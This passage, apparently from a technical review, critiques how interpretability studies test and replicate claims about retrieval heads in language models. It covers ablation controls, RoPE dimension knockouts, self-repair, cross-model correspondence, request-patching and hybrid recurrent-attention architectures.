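The control is a random set of components from the rest of the model, with the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks as the candidate set. Li and Subramani studied six tasks in five models, and two of the tasks require information from the prompt. Removing a candidate set usually did more harm than removing its control. However, removing the set found for a task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing the sets found for the other five. With a second detection method, the gap was 5.4 points. A set can therefore do more harm than a random control without being specific to its task. Many of the components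 shared between tasks were MLP blocks, so a set containing only attention heads might be more specific.

Testing whether heads are specific to retrieval requires a comparison task that the model can perform without looking anything up. *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, by Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, used eight tasks that each extract a fact from company filings. Within each of three models, ablating the heads found for one task also damaged performance on many of the other tasks. Since all eight tasks require a lookup, this result fits a common pool of retrieval heads and doesn't count against their specificity to retrieval.

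Even then, the score may need a second baseline. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) gave agents written records of earlier attempts at a task, then masked 10 retrieval heads in a Qwen model and 5 in a Llama model. Masking these heads substantially reduced the benefit of the records, while masking random heads had little effect. This is useful evidence from a task other than the needle test. To rule out that the masking simply harms the agent's performance in general, a replicator would also mask the same heads in an agent that has no records.

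### What Bayram's knockout shows

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, a June 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Cengizhan Bayram, reports one of the clearest knockouts of retrieval heads and shows several ways a similar test can mislead. The needle is a random five-character passphrase placed in text from old books. The main detector scores a head by how often its highest attention weight at the answer position falls on the needle.

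The knockout set the outputs of all detected heads to zero and used 50 prompts at each of three lengths. Recall fell from 1.00 to 0.00 in OLMo-2 and to 0.58 in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing random heads did not change recall, so Li and Subramani's measure of necessity would be 1.00 for OLMo-2 and 0.42 for Qwen.

The scoring exaggerates the contrast, because one wrong character makes the whole answer count as wrong. If a damaged model copied each of the five characters correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would score $0.9^5 = 0.59$. Qwen's 0.58 could therefore come from a model that still copies nine characters in ten. A model that copied only a third of the characters would score about 0.004, practically the same as OLMo-2's zero. Scoring each character separately would show how much of the ability remains.

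Bayram calls the result a double dissociation, which normally means that removing one part damages task A but not task B, while removing another damages B but not A. Here removing the random heads damages nothing, so this is a single dissociation, although a very strong one. The random heads in the knockout did not have to come from the same layers as the retrieval heads. Bayram also measured the effect on ordinary text only in the later experiments, which remove much less.

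### A task that is too easy or too hard

The later experiments change parts of heads. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) tells a model where tokens are by rotating the queries and keys through angles that grow with position. It divides the 128 dimensions of a head into 64 pairs, and each pair rotates at its own speed:

$$\text{frequency of pair } i = \theta^{-2i/128}$$

OLMo-2 uses a rotary base $\theta$ of 500,000. The first pairs of dimensions turn quickly and respond to small differences in position, while the last pairs turn very slowly. Chiang and Yogatama (2025) argued in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* that the fast-turning dimensions help little over long distances. Bayram credits them with first showing that masking the slow dimensions of retrieval heads harms answers about long texts, and set out to repeat that result with more controls.

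In the first attempt, Bayram zeroed 16 dimensions in each of OLMo-2's 30 strongest heads, one head at a time, and recall stayed at 1.00 in every case. A model that finds every passphrase can lose some of its margin without making a mistake, so this result provides very little evidence about whether the heads contribute.

Bayram then changed all 30 heads at once, on 200 prompts of 4,096 tokens. Zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions lowered recall to 0.885. It stayed at 1.00 with the 16 fastest dimensions or 16 random ones zeroed, and also with the slowest ones zeroed in other heads from the same layers. Three repetitions gave values between 0.860 and 0.910. The effect grew with the number of dimensions:

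| Dimensions zeroed in each head | Recall, slowest dimensions | Recall, random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

Removing 32 dimensions gives the largest contrast. Removing 8 has too little effect to show much, and at 64, removing random dimensions also ruins recall. A replication that tested only 8 or only 64 could miss most of the contrast.

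Bayram concludes that the slow dimensions encode long-range position. But over 4,096 tokens, the eight slowest pairs of dimensions in OLMo-2 turn by less than 3 degrees, so they carry almost no information about position at this length. They may instead matter because a query and a key that match in these dimensions still match at any distance. The experiment shows that the heads depend on these dimensions, but not which explanation is correct.

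Fine measurement is also more important when the model's accuracy is near its ceiling. An experimenter who records the logit difference between the right passphrase and a wrong one can detect a loss long before the model makes an error, even when only one head changes.

The opposite problem arises when the unmodified model does badly. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) ablated heads in Qwen and Gemma models on tasks that required finding a particular record or counting the items in a category. When the models reasoned in writing, their accuracy at naming the next item was 69% to 100%, and removing many selected heads did clearly more harm than removing random heads from the same layers. When they answered directly, accuracy was only 13% to 29% before any ablation, and the difference between removing selected and random heads was weaker and less consistent. The study warns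 against comparing head importance between the two conditions, because the outcomes and the eligible prompts differed.

### Changing too few of the heads

Bayram's most useful result for replicators is that the measured effect grew as the intervention covered more of the detected heads. The effect is recall with the slowest dimensions zeroed minus recall with the fastest zeroed, so a negative number means the slow dimensions matter more. In Mistral-7B, changing 30 of the 97 detected heads (31%) gave a difference of −0.005, changing 62% gave −0.225, and changing all of them gave −0.69. In Qwen2.5-14B, the difference was −0.045 at 30% coverage, −0.585 at 50%, and −0.975 at 100%.

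Stopping at 30 heads would have led to the conclusion that the slow dimensions do not matter in Mistral. Using a fixed number of heads also makes comparisons between models unreliable, since 30 heads are about half of those detected in Qwen2.5-7B but less than a third in Mistral. But the share of heads changed does not explain every difference between models. When Bayram changed half of the detected heads in each of five models, the effect was −0.72 in Qwen2.5-7B and only −0.125 in OLMo-2.

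Coverage is a fraction of the *detected* heads, so it depends on the detector. If a method finds only half of the heads that retrieve, 100% coverage still leaves the other half working. A small effect at full coverage can mean the detected heads matter little or that the detector missed many of the important ones.

### When the control heads are retrieval heads

At 50% coverage, Mistral seemed to fail the specificity test. Zeroing dimensions in the detected heads had an effect of only −0.14, but zeroing the same dimensions in supposedly unrelated control heads from the same layers reduced recall to 0.00. On its face, this means the control heads were more important for retrieval than the detected heads.

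Bayram repeated the experiment with a stricter detector, which measures attention from each token of the correct answer back to the needle. The effect then became −1.0, and recall stayed at 1.00 when the control heads were changed. The first detector had probably missed important retrieval heads, which went into the pool of "unrelated" heads, and some of them ended up in the control group. A drop in recall when the control heads are changed can therefore be a sign of poor detection.

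This explanation is convincing but is based on few runs. Bayram used the stricter detector on only two of the five models, with one random seed each, and only after the problem appeared. A researcher who keeps trying detectors will eventually find one that makes the controls look clean, so a replication should name its detector in advance. The preprint also gives two values for the faulty control in Mistral, 0.00 in one comparison and 0.585 in another, without explaining the difference.

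Zeroing 16 slow dimensions raised perplexity on ordinary text by 0.9% in OLMo-2 but by about 10% in Qwen2.5-7B. Higher perplexity means that a model predicts the text less well. Bayram had decided beforehand to call the effect specific if the relative rise in perplexity was less than 0.33 of the relative fall in recall. Both models passed, but Qwen passed only because its recall fell so far. A fixed limit on the rise in perplexity would be a better criterion, because the amount of general damage allowed would not then increase with the loss of recall. Bayram accepts that the dimensions in Qwen also matter for general language modelling.

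### What agreement between two detectors rescues

Bayram also found that retrieval heads had smaller query weights than other heads in Qwen2.5-7B and larger ones in OLMo-2, with both detectors giving the same direction in each model. Yet the detectors' lists of heads in Qwen had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.22, so they shared a little over a third of their members. When Bayram repeated the experiment on slow dimensions in Qwen, the overlap was lower, at 0.14. Recall nevertheless fell by 0.925 with the first detector's list and by 1.0 with the second's.

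This agreement supports the general claim that heads which attend to the needle depend on their slow dimensions, at least in Qwen, because the result holds for both ways of choosing the heads. It doesn't support any claim about which heads retrieve, because most heads on one list are missing from the other. If changing the heads on either list is enough to destroy recall, neither list includes every head the model needs.

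The heads on both lists might also do all of the retrieval. A replicator could test this by changing only the shared heads, then only the heads unique to each list. If changing the shared heads alone accounts for the collapse in recall, the set of heads doing the retrieval is much smaller than either detector's list. If changing the heads unique to each list also destroys recall, retrieval is spread over more heads than either detector found.

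Agreement on direction is a modest standard, because two unrelated measurements agree in sign half the time. The query-weight result is stronger because the effects were also similar in size, at −0.58 and −0.62 standard deviations in Qwen and +0.28 and +0.45 in OLMo-2. But it describes the heads' weights and does not show that those weights cause retrieval. Zeroing the dimensions with the largest query weights left OLMo-2's recall at 1.00.

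### Backup heads and shared work

Suppose that head A normally supplies the passphrase and that head B supplies it only when A's contribution is missing. Ablating either head alone leaves the answer intact, so neither is necessary, even though A supplied the passphrase in the normal run.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found this kind of compensation in factual recall. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, another made up for it. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and might have led it to develop backups.

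*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the compensation for individual heads. It compares the change in the answer's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head adds to that logit without passing through later layers:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If ablating a head lowers its direct effect on the logit by 2 but the logit falls by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.5. This compensation is called self-repair. One study resampled heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. The repair was incomplete, so a small loss usually remained. A logit measure can detect that loss even when the exact-match score stays at 1.00.

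LOCOS scores also measure direct effects, so a replicator can make the same comparison for retrieval heads. If a head has a high LOCOS score but ablating it barely changes the logit, it may well have a backup. To check, the replicator can ablate it again while holding every other head's output at its value from the normal run. If the logit now falls, the head was involved, and other heads had compensated for its ablation in the first test.

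*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* found that masking the active heads made literal copying fail almost completely, which suggests that backup heads have a limited ability to compensate in this task. The model generated each token again after the masking, so all the other heads could have taken over.

A sharp rise in damage with coverage, like the one in Qwen2.5-14B between 30% and 50%, would be expected if many heads share the retrieval and any sufficiently large group of them can do it. It could also mean that the detector ranked the most important heads between 31st and 51st. Removing only those 21 heads would distinguish the two explanations. Recall should collapse if they are the most important heads, but if the retrieval is shared, the top 30 should be enough to maintain it.

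Redundancy also complicates tests of sufficiency. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of low-resource languages, ran one such test by keeping only the selected heads and ablating the rest. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, a comparison set of heads with relevance scores near zero retained 69.9% of the full model's accuracy when the other heads were zero-ablated. Removing the comparison set instead lowered accuracy by only 5.59%. The study suggests that redundancy, or the removal of other heads that had been interfering, can produce such results. A set of heads can therefore be nearly sufficient without being the one the model normally uses.

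### What a necessary head transmits

A head that passes the ablation and restoration tests may not carry the passphrase. It could instead keep the question available to later heads, or maintain some other condition that retrieval requires. Quirke tested this distinction in a study first posted in June 2026, which separates four kinds of evidence: removing a head damages the task, a simple classifier can read task information from the head's activation, restoring the activation repairs the damage, and moving the activation into another prompt transfers the function.

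The study covers arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times in three models. None of these tasks tests retrieval, but the same reasoning applies to claims about retrieval. In the clock-time example from Qwen, the 82% repair came from restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt's tokens. Restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%, so the head acts while the model processes the prompt. In the transfer test, the activation from an addition prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, which would have looked like successful transfer if the control activation had not raised it by 1.338.

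Other heads transferred nothing. One in Llama repaired all of the damage in the digits task, but moving its activation changed the other answer's log-probability by only 0.001. Quirke tested representative heads and sets of heads for transfer, and none passed. Yet classifiers could identify the type of task from the selected sets with 76% to 93% accuracy. Information can be present in an activation without the model using it there, much as a head can attend to the needle without passing on the answer.

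The heads may still carry an operation despite these failures. Quirke ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The study also checked its method on a task direction already known to work. That direction raised success from 0.267 to 0.800 when the receiving prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. A failed transfer may therefore show only that the receiving prompt overrode what was transferred.

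For retrieval, the equivalent test uses two documents with different passphrases. The replicator runs the model on both and copies the candidate heads' activations at the answer position from the first run into the second. If the heads carry the passphrase, the model should now write the first document's passphrase. As a control, the replicator copies activations from a third document that has the same passphrase as the second, which should leave the answer unchanged. The test can also show whether the heads carry the passphrase itself or only its position, if the two passphrases are at different positions and the second document has a decoy code where the first has its passphrase. If the heads carry only the position, the model would write the decoy.

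## Repeating the finding across training runs, sizes, families and architectures

All of these interventions can succeed in one model without showing that another model retrieves information the same way. Head numbers do not correspond between models, so a replicator using a new model first has to decide what counts as finding the mechanism in the same place.

### Five ways for two heads to correspond

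Trott proposes five axes along which a part of one model can correspond to a part of another. For retrieval heads, they give five different claims:

- Function: both models have heads whose removal makes them fail the needle test.
- Position: the heads are at the same absolute depth (layer 16) or the same relative depth (halfway up).
- Development: the heads appear after about the same amount of training.
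- Relation: the heads have the same connections to other parts, for example because both read what an earlier kind of head has written.
- Configuration: the heads' weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights.

Trott treats function as the minimum standard and the other four axes as further evidence that two mechanisms are alike. Mechanisms can match on one axis and differ on another. The retrieval heads that *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* found in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2 match in how they attend to the needle but differ in configuration, because their query weights differ from those of other heads in opposite directions. Induction heads are the best example so far of a mechanism that recurs across models, since Trott cites evidence that they match on every axis except configuration.

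The value of a match also depends on how much the two models already have in common.

| What changes | What the models still share | How to match heads | What a match would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Architecture, data and training method | Function, layer, time of emergence | The mechanism does not depend on the starting weights |
| Training stage | The training run | Head address | The mechanism persists once it has formed |
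| Size | Developer, design and often data | Function, relative depth | The mechanism does not depend on one scale |
| Fine-tuned derivative | Most of what the weights encode | Head address | Further training has not moved the mechanism |
| Family | The transformer design | Function, relative depth | The mechanism does not depend on one developer's choices |
| Architecture | The task of predicting text | Function, relations | The mechanism does not depend on having attention in every layer |

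### Other random seeds and earlier stages of training

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on "1-back" heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. The study used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size. At 16 points in training, Trott measured how much attention each head gave to the preceding token in ten English stories.

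In all four sizes, strong 1-back attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The curve for the strongest head correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of one size and at 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and the attention rose faster and higher. The heads' positions were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and their positions varied even more between sizes.

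Trott concludes that these heads are systematic in when they appear but not in where. The evidence about timing is weaker than the correlations suggest, because two curves that both start near zero and rise once will correlate strongly even if they rise at somewhat different times. No more than four of the 16 checkpoints come after step 1,000, so heads that formed at steps 1,100 and 1,900 would look the same. Trott also measured only attention, and notes that the study did not test what the heads contribute to the output.

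A larger study of seeds looked at all heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 variants of small GPT-style models from scratch. They made 50 training runs for each variant with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 5 for each with 12 layers. To compare two runs, they took a head's attention pattern on a prompt and looked for the most similar pattern among the heads of the same layer in the other run. A head's stability is this best similarity, averaged over the other runs:

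$$S(h) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{h'}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\!\big(A^{m}_{h}(p),\,A^{n}_{h'}(p)\big)$$

Here $h$ is a head in run $m$, $h'$ ranges over the heads in the same layer of run $n$, $N$ is the number of runs, $P$ is the set of prompts and $A(p)$ is the attention pattern on prompt $p$. Because the formula takes the best match, the arbitrary order of heads does not matter.

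In an 8-layer model, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Across the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way up. Allowing heads to be matched across layers raised the stability scores only slightly. The best match for most heads was still at a similar depth, but heads in the middle layers matched those in neighbouring layers more often.

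The dip in the middle layers matters for retrieval because the published lists of retrieval heads include many from those layers. But the scores are hard to interpret as a degree of replication. Attention weights are never negative, and many heads put a lot of weight on the first token, so even unrelated heads can have fairly similar patterns. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours, while those in the middle are more distinctive. A head with many near-duplicates is easy to match in another run, so part of the dip may reflect how varied the middle heads are rather than a failure to replicate. Comparing each score with the average similarity of non-matching heads would help separate the two.

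Two other findings affect how far the result extends to large models. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and needle tests use prompts of thousands of tokens. However, training with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks the weights separately from its other updates, made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable than training with Adam did, and barely reduced prediction quality. The Adam results may therefore overstate the instability of models trained with AdamW. The largest model tested had 124 million parameters, and Bali and colleagues did not test retrieval.

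They also found that the residual stream differed less between runs than the heads did. They measured the stream with a different similarity index, so the two sets of scores are not on the same scale, but a difference in this direction is plausible because several arrangements of heads can write the same information into the stream. So a claim that a layer's stream holds the question may hold across seeds even if a claim about particular heads does not.

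In small models trained on a single problem, changing the seed can change the circuit itself rather than just rearrange its parts. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes two models that learned qualitatively different circuits for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) from different starting weights. The direct test for retrieval heads would be to run a copy detector and a masking experiment on several seeds of one model. The Pythia seeds make this possible if the models can pass a short needle test.

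### Why derivatives of one base model count once

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so a mechanism will stay in the same heads unless the further training moves it. Finding it there again is then like testing the base model twice. This fits Wu and colleagues' results, in which correlations were high between base models and their derivatives but close to zero between families. Zhao and colleagues could also match heads by index between models fine-tuned on different datasets, which works only because the models share an ancestor.

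Suppose a replicator finds late retrieval heads in a Llama model, its chat version and its long-context version, but not in OLMo-2. Because the three Llama models share a lineage, the result is one lineage for the claim and one against, even though three of the four models agree with it. A replication should therefore report results by lineage. Wu and colleagues' eleven models come from four families, so they provide four tests of whether retrieval heads exist. Comparisons within each family instead test whether fine-tuning moves the heads.

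Distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one, creates a less obvious kind of dependence. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) found critical retrieval heads in layers 16 and 17 of both Llama-3.1-8B and Llamba-8B. Llamba has no attention layers, but its developers distilled it from Llama-3.1-8B, so the match probably comes from the teacher. Their third model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, is better evidence of a match between architectures because it is not a distilled Llama. Its critical heads are in layers 35 and 36 of 64, also just past the middle.

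*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) deliberately builds its hybrid model from a teacher, Llama-3.2-1B. The hybrid keeps the 20 attention heads that mattered most for retrieval in the teacher and replaces the other 492 with recurrent heads. Only 5 of the replacements turned out to be similarly important for retrieval. This shows that the hybrid still uses the heads it kept, but it is only weak evidence of where retrieval would happen in a model trained from scratch. The paper places the teacher's retrieval heads in "upper layers", meaning layers 8 to 10, which are also just past the middle of the model's 16 layers.

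Shared ancestry can be hard to spot when models have different names. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) reports that image-retrieval heads are in the same middle layers in four vision-language models from the InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL series. It treats the series as independent because different organisations trained them on different data. However, all four models have 36 blocks, the same number as the text model Qwen3-8B. If both organisations started from Qwen3 weights, the heads' shared position could be inherited. A replicator should check which language model each system was built from before counting it as a separate test.

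### What carries over between families

Anand and colleagues asked whether removing retrieval heads affects models from different families in the same way. For each of the eight company-filings tasks, they used a query-focused detector to rank the heads in three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, removed the top ones and measured accuracy on all eight tasks. For each task in each model, this shows how much removing the task's top-ranked heads lowers accuracy across the tasks, and how much accuracy on that task falls when heads are removed.

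The first measure hardly carried over between models. After adjusting for the number of heads removed, the damage caused by removing a task's heads in one model predicted little of the variation in another ($R^2$ of 0.02 to 0.15). The second measure carried over better, with an $R^2$ of 0.18 to 0.59. Tasks that were fragile in one model were somewhat likely to be fragile in another, but removing a task's heads could be especially damaging in one model without being so in another.

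Anand and colleagues conclude that the models extract facts with different populations of heads. This is reasonable, but the low correlations between models could have a simpler cause. Within each model, removing the heads found for one task damaged many of the other tasks, so the eight sets of heads may overlap heavily. If they do, removing any one set will do about as much damage as removing another, and most of the remaining differences may be noise. Noise would not correlate between models even if their mechanisms were identical. Repeating the detection in the same model with new filings would show how high the correlation could be.

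The agreement about fragile tasks may also arise because these tasks depend more on retrieval, or just because they are harder and any damage to the model makes it fail them. The activation patching supports a role for retrieval. Restoring the detected heads' clean outputs recovered much or nearly all of the log-probability that the answer had lost through ablation, while restoring random heads or other heads from the same layers did not. But to explain why particular tasks are fragile, a replicator would have to compare tasks on which the intact models have similar margins.

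Relations between tasks also carried over between models better than positions did in *Beyond Patching* (2026), which groups tasks by how similar their circuits are. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M had almost the same groups, which covered comparing numbers, subject–verb agreement, factual recall and gendered pronouns. The one difference was that a task linking people to professions left the pronoun group in Pythia-160M. The study used the same similarity cut-off for both models, so nobody could adjust the groups to match. However, the first five layers of Pythia-160M contained no components assigned to any task or group.

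Models that behave similarly can differ in how they do a task. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examined how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. Qwen models of different sizes had a consistent circuit in which a few attention heads write the relevant signal. Models from other families could also do the task, but in them that information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. Comparing numbers is not retrieval, but the same problem can arise when replicating retrieval claims. A replicator who tested only Qwen models could have collected several agreeing results and still drawn the wrong conclusion about transformers in general.

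To attribute a difference in results to the models, the replicator has to keep the method fixed. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a suitable design that applies one discovery algorithm to six model families on two tasks. Each of the twelve combinations of family and task includes a comparison with random components and a check of whether resampling the data gives the same circuit. For retrieval heads, the needle, the text lengths, the detector and the share of heads removed should also stay the same.

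### Request-patching in 18 models

The broadest test of location concerns layers, and it is Variengien and Winsor's patching experiment, in which a model answers one prompt's question from another prompt's story. They call this request-patching. Let $R_1$ and $C_1$ be the question (the request) and the story (the context) in the first prompt, and $R_2$ and $C_2$ those in the second. The experimenter copies the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, and records which of three answers the model gives:

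- $R_2(C_2)$, the second prompt's own answer, means that the copied state had no effect on the choice of answer.
- $R_1(C_2)$, the first question answered from the second story, means that the state carried the request.
- $R_1(C_1)$, the first prompt's answer, means that the state already held the answer.

In Pythia-2.8b, copying the first prompt's residual stream into the second prompt before layer 13 did not change the second prompt's answer. When it was copied at layers 15 and 16, the model answered the first question from the second story as accurately as it normally answers questions. When it was copied after layer 27, the model gave the first prompt's answer. Anyone who reimplements the procedure should follow this description rather than the paper's formal definitions of the first and last boundaries, which appear to swap $R_1(C_1)$ and $R_2(C_2)$.

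Variengien and Winsor repeated the experiment on GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 models. They kept the 106 combinations of model and task in which the intact model was more than 70% accurate. On one question-answering task, every model that could do the task had a range of layers, somewhere between 40% and 80% of its depth, where the copied state carried the request. The range looked the same in the base and fine-tuned versions of Falcon, which is expected because one was trained from the other. Request-patching also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the state does not depend on the prompt's layout.

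The best-known figure, 98 successes in 106 combinations, supports a narrower claim than the depth range does, because it uses whichever layer gave the strongest effect for each combination. It shows that nearly every combination has a layer at which the request can be moved separately from the story, but the depth of that layer can vary. In most models, for instance, the best layer came earlier for induction tasks, which only require the model to continue a repeated pattern. In Llama 2 70B, the best layers for all tasks fell between 39 and 43. The main exception to the overall finding was abstract induction in large models, where request-patching seemed to be absent. Variengien and Winsor suggest that wide models may solve such a simple task differently.

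The regularity disappeared at the level of individual heads. In Pythia-2.8b, some heads helped retrieve a city's name only for particular cities. Head 9 in layer 22, for example, contributed appreciably only when the answer was "Cusco". The heads that supplied the answer also varied with the wording of the input, even though the switch from request to answer happened at similar layers. This fits Bali and colleagues' finding that the residual stream is more stable than the heads. A replication can therefore confirm the location of a stage without finding the same heads. The case study covered only one model and one kind of question.

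Request-patching can't show what the moved request contains. The request might specify a name to look for, or the position in the text where the answer should be. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) designed a version that distinguishes these possibilities in twelve models from nine families. In the first story, the ball belongs to Alice, and row 14 places her in the office. In the second, Alice is in the garden, and row 14 places Bob in the kitchen. If copying a state from the first story into the second makes the model favour "garden", the state carries the name. Favouring "kitchen" would mean that it carries the row, and favouring "office" would mean that it carries a finished answer.

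At the layer where the effect of the name was greatest, the copied state mainly carried "Alice", along with a weaker pointer to the row. Across that layer, the effect of the name fell and that of the finished answer rose in all 23 depth profiles measured. The layer contained attention in every model, including the five of the twelve that, unlike ordinary transformers, have attention in only some of their layers.

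### Hybrid models as a test of what attention does

Hybrid models combine a few attention layers with many recurrent layers (commonly state-space or linear-attention layers), which compress everything the model has read into a fixed-size memory. An attention layer can access every earlier token within its window, while a recurrent layer has only its memory. Researchers can therefore use hybrids to test whether retrieval happens in the attention layers or the recurrent layers, which an ordinary transformer does not allow.

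Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6 on the sandwich needle in 100 prompts of up to 4,096 tokens. With all attention heads set to zero, all three models scored zero, and giving them the text and question twice did not help. RecurrentGemma-2B scored 50.3% with its attention intact. Hiding only the needle from attention while the model wrote its answer lowered the score to 3.7%, and hiding everything except the needle raised it to 85.7%.

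General damage is an unlikely explanation for the zero scores. Without attention, Jamba lost only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. It lost about 42 points on MMLU, but MMLU answers are given as the letter of the correct option, and Bick and colleagues argue that finding this letter in the prompt is itself a retrieval task. In a shortened Llama-3.1-8B, removing one critical head lowered MMLU accuracy from 66% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. MMLU is therefore a poor choice when the control task must not require lookup, even though Wu and colleagues' masking barely affected Mistral's MMLU score.

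Bick and colleagues describe retrieval as two steps. A gather head condenses each segment of the prompt, such as an answer option, into its last token. An aggregate head in a later layer then reads these summaries and picks out the relevant one. In the hybrid Zamba2-7B, they disabled aggregation in nine attention heads (six elsewhere in the paper) and left all recurrent layers intact. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on knowledge tests stayed at about 70%.

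Both studies provide good evidence that hybrids need attention to retrieve. Michalak and Abreu also conclude that retrieval depends only on attention, not on the recurrent layers. Their experiments can't establish this because none of them removed or altered a recurrent layer. If retrieval needs both kinds of layer, removing attention alone would still bring the score to zero.

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, tested retrieval in Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H models. Each prompt listed eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel", and asked for the value of one key. Removing the first recurrent layer while leaving every attention layer intact reduced accuracy to 0.05 or less in the models studied.

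A drop in retrieval accuracy after removing part of a model is, on its own, weak evidence about where retrieval happens. When Zeng and colleagues removed the recurrent computation from all three layers of the first block of Qwen3.5-9B, perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.6 to 1,059, which means the model could hardly process language at all. Replacing the block with a simple linear map of each token restored perfect accuracy on the retrieval task, so the block seems to preserve which token is which.

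Zeng and colleagues transplanted the output of the three recurrent layers just before layer 19 of 32, the attention layer that does the lookup, between prompts that asked about different keys, changing only the last token position. In 97% to 99% of cases, the model then gave the value of the key that the other prompt asked about. No other recurrent block had this effect, so these three layers supply the request that the attention layer uses for its search.

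Testing whether the same block is necessary can also give misleading results when models differ in size. Removing it from Qwen3.5-9B left accuracy at 1.00 because later attention layers recovered the answer, even though layer 19's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Qwen3.5-0.8B lacks this redundancy, and the equivalent removal lowered its accuracy to 0.13. Measured by accuracy alone, the finding from the small model would have failed to replicate in the large one, even though the block does the same job in both.

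Zeng and colleagues also tested correspondence between families directly by replacing blocks in Granite with the equivalent blocks from Qwen3.5-9B, which uses a different kind of recurrent layer. Retrieval accuracy returned to between 0.92 and 0.94 without any change to either model's weights. Showing that one model's component works in the other is stronger evidence of a common function than finding similar components at similar depths.

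Kale and colleagues found a similar division of labour in other hybrid models. In Nemotron-H, the four attention layers accounted for 95% of the conversion from name to answer. Swapping the outputs of selected recurrent layers before the lookup changed which name the attention layer searched for.

They also found some retrieval after the last attention layer, which contradicts the claim of exclusivity more directly. When they wrote a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers that follow it, the answer moved toward the new fact in four of seven hybrids, and the new fact's odds were multiplied by 1.3 to 2.7. The effect is modest, and neither architecture nor training explains which models show it. It also varied with the task, since in Nemotron-H it appeared with objects and places but not in an equivalent task with numbers.

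Layer order is another reason not to compare depths in hybrids with depths in transformers. Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, trained small hybrids on recall tasks and found that attention layers contributed most across the designs. But they also proved that, under fixed limits on memory, each layer order is best for some task. In a simple case, an attention layer finds an item within its window and a recurrent layer carries it to the end of the text. The answer reaches the output through a late recurrent layer, although attention found it much earlier.

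Prompt length may explain part of the disagreement about recurrent memory. Kale and colleagues used stories with 17 facts, which a fixed-size memory can hold more easily than a few thousand tokens of essays. Repeating their memory swap at several text lengths, and running Michalak and Abreu's needle test on the same hybrids, would show whether the recurrent contribution disappears as the text gets longer. Both groups studied RecurrentGemma-9B, so it would be a natural first model to test.

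## How the location of stored facts fared under replication

Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly tested the claim that a model recalls a fact in the MLP blocks of its early to middle layers, while it processes the last token of the subject's name. They first changed the measurements, then asked whether the location predicts where to edit a fact, and then studied other model families.

### Causal tracing on one fact

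The claim comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and used a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", the method takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. The experimenter saves all its activations and the probability of "Seattle", $P$.
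2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability falls to $P_*$.
3. In the restoration run, the experimenter adds the noise again but puts back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The rest of the model computes as usual and gives a probability $P_{*,\text{restored}}$.

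$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{*,\text{restored}} - P_*$$

If restoring one vector makes "Seattle" likely again, that vector carries information the model needs. Repeating this test for every token and layer produces a map of where restoration has this effect.

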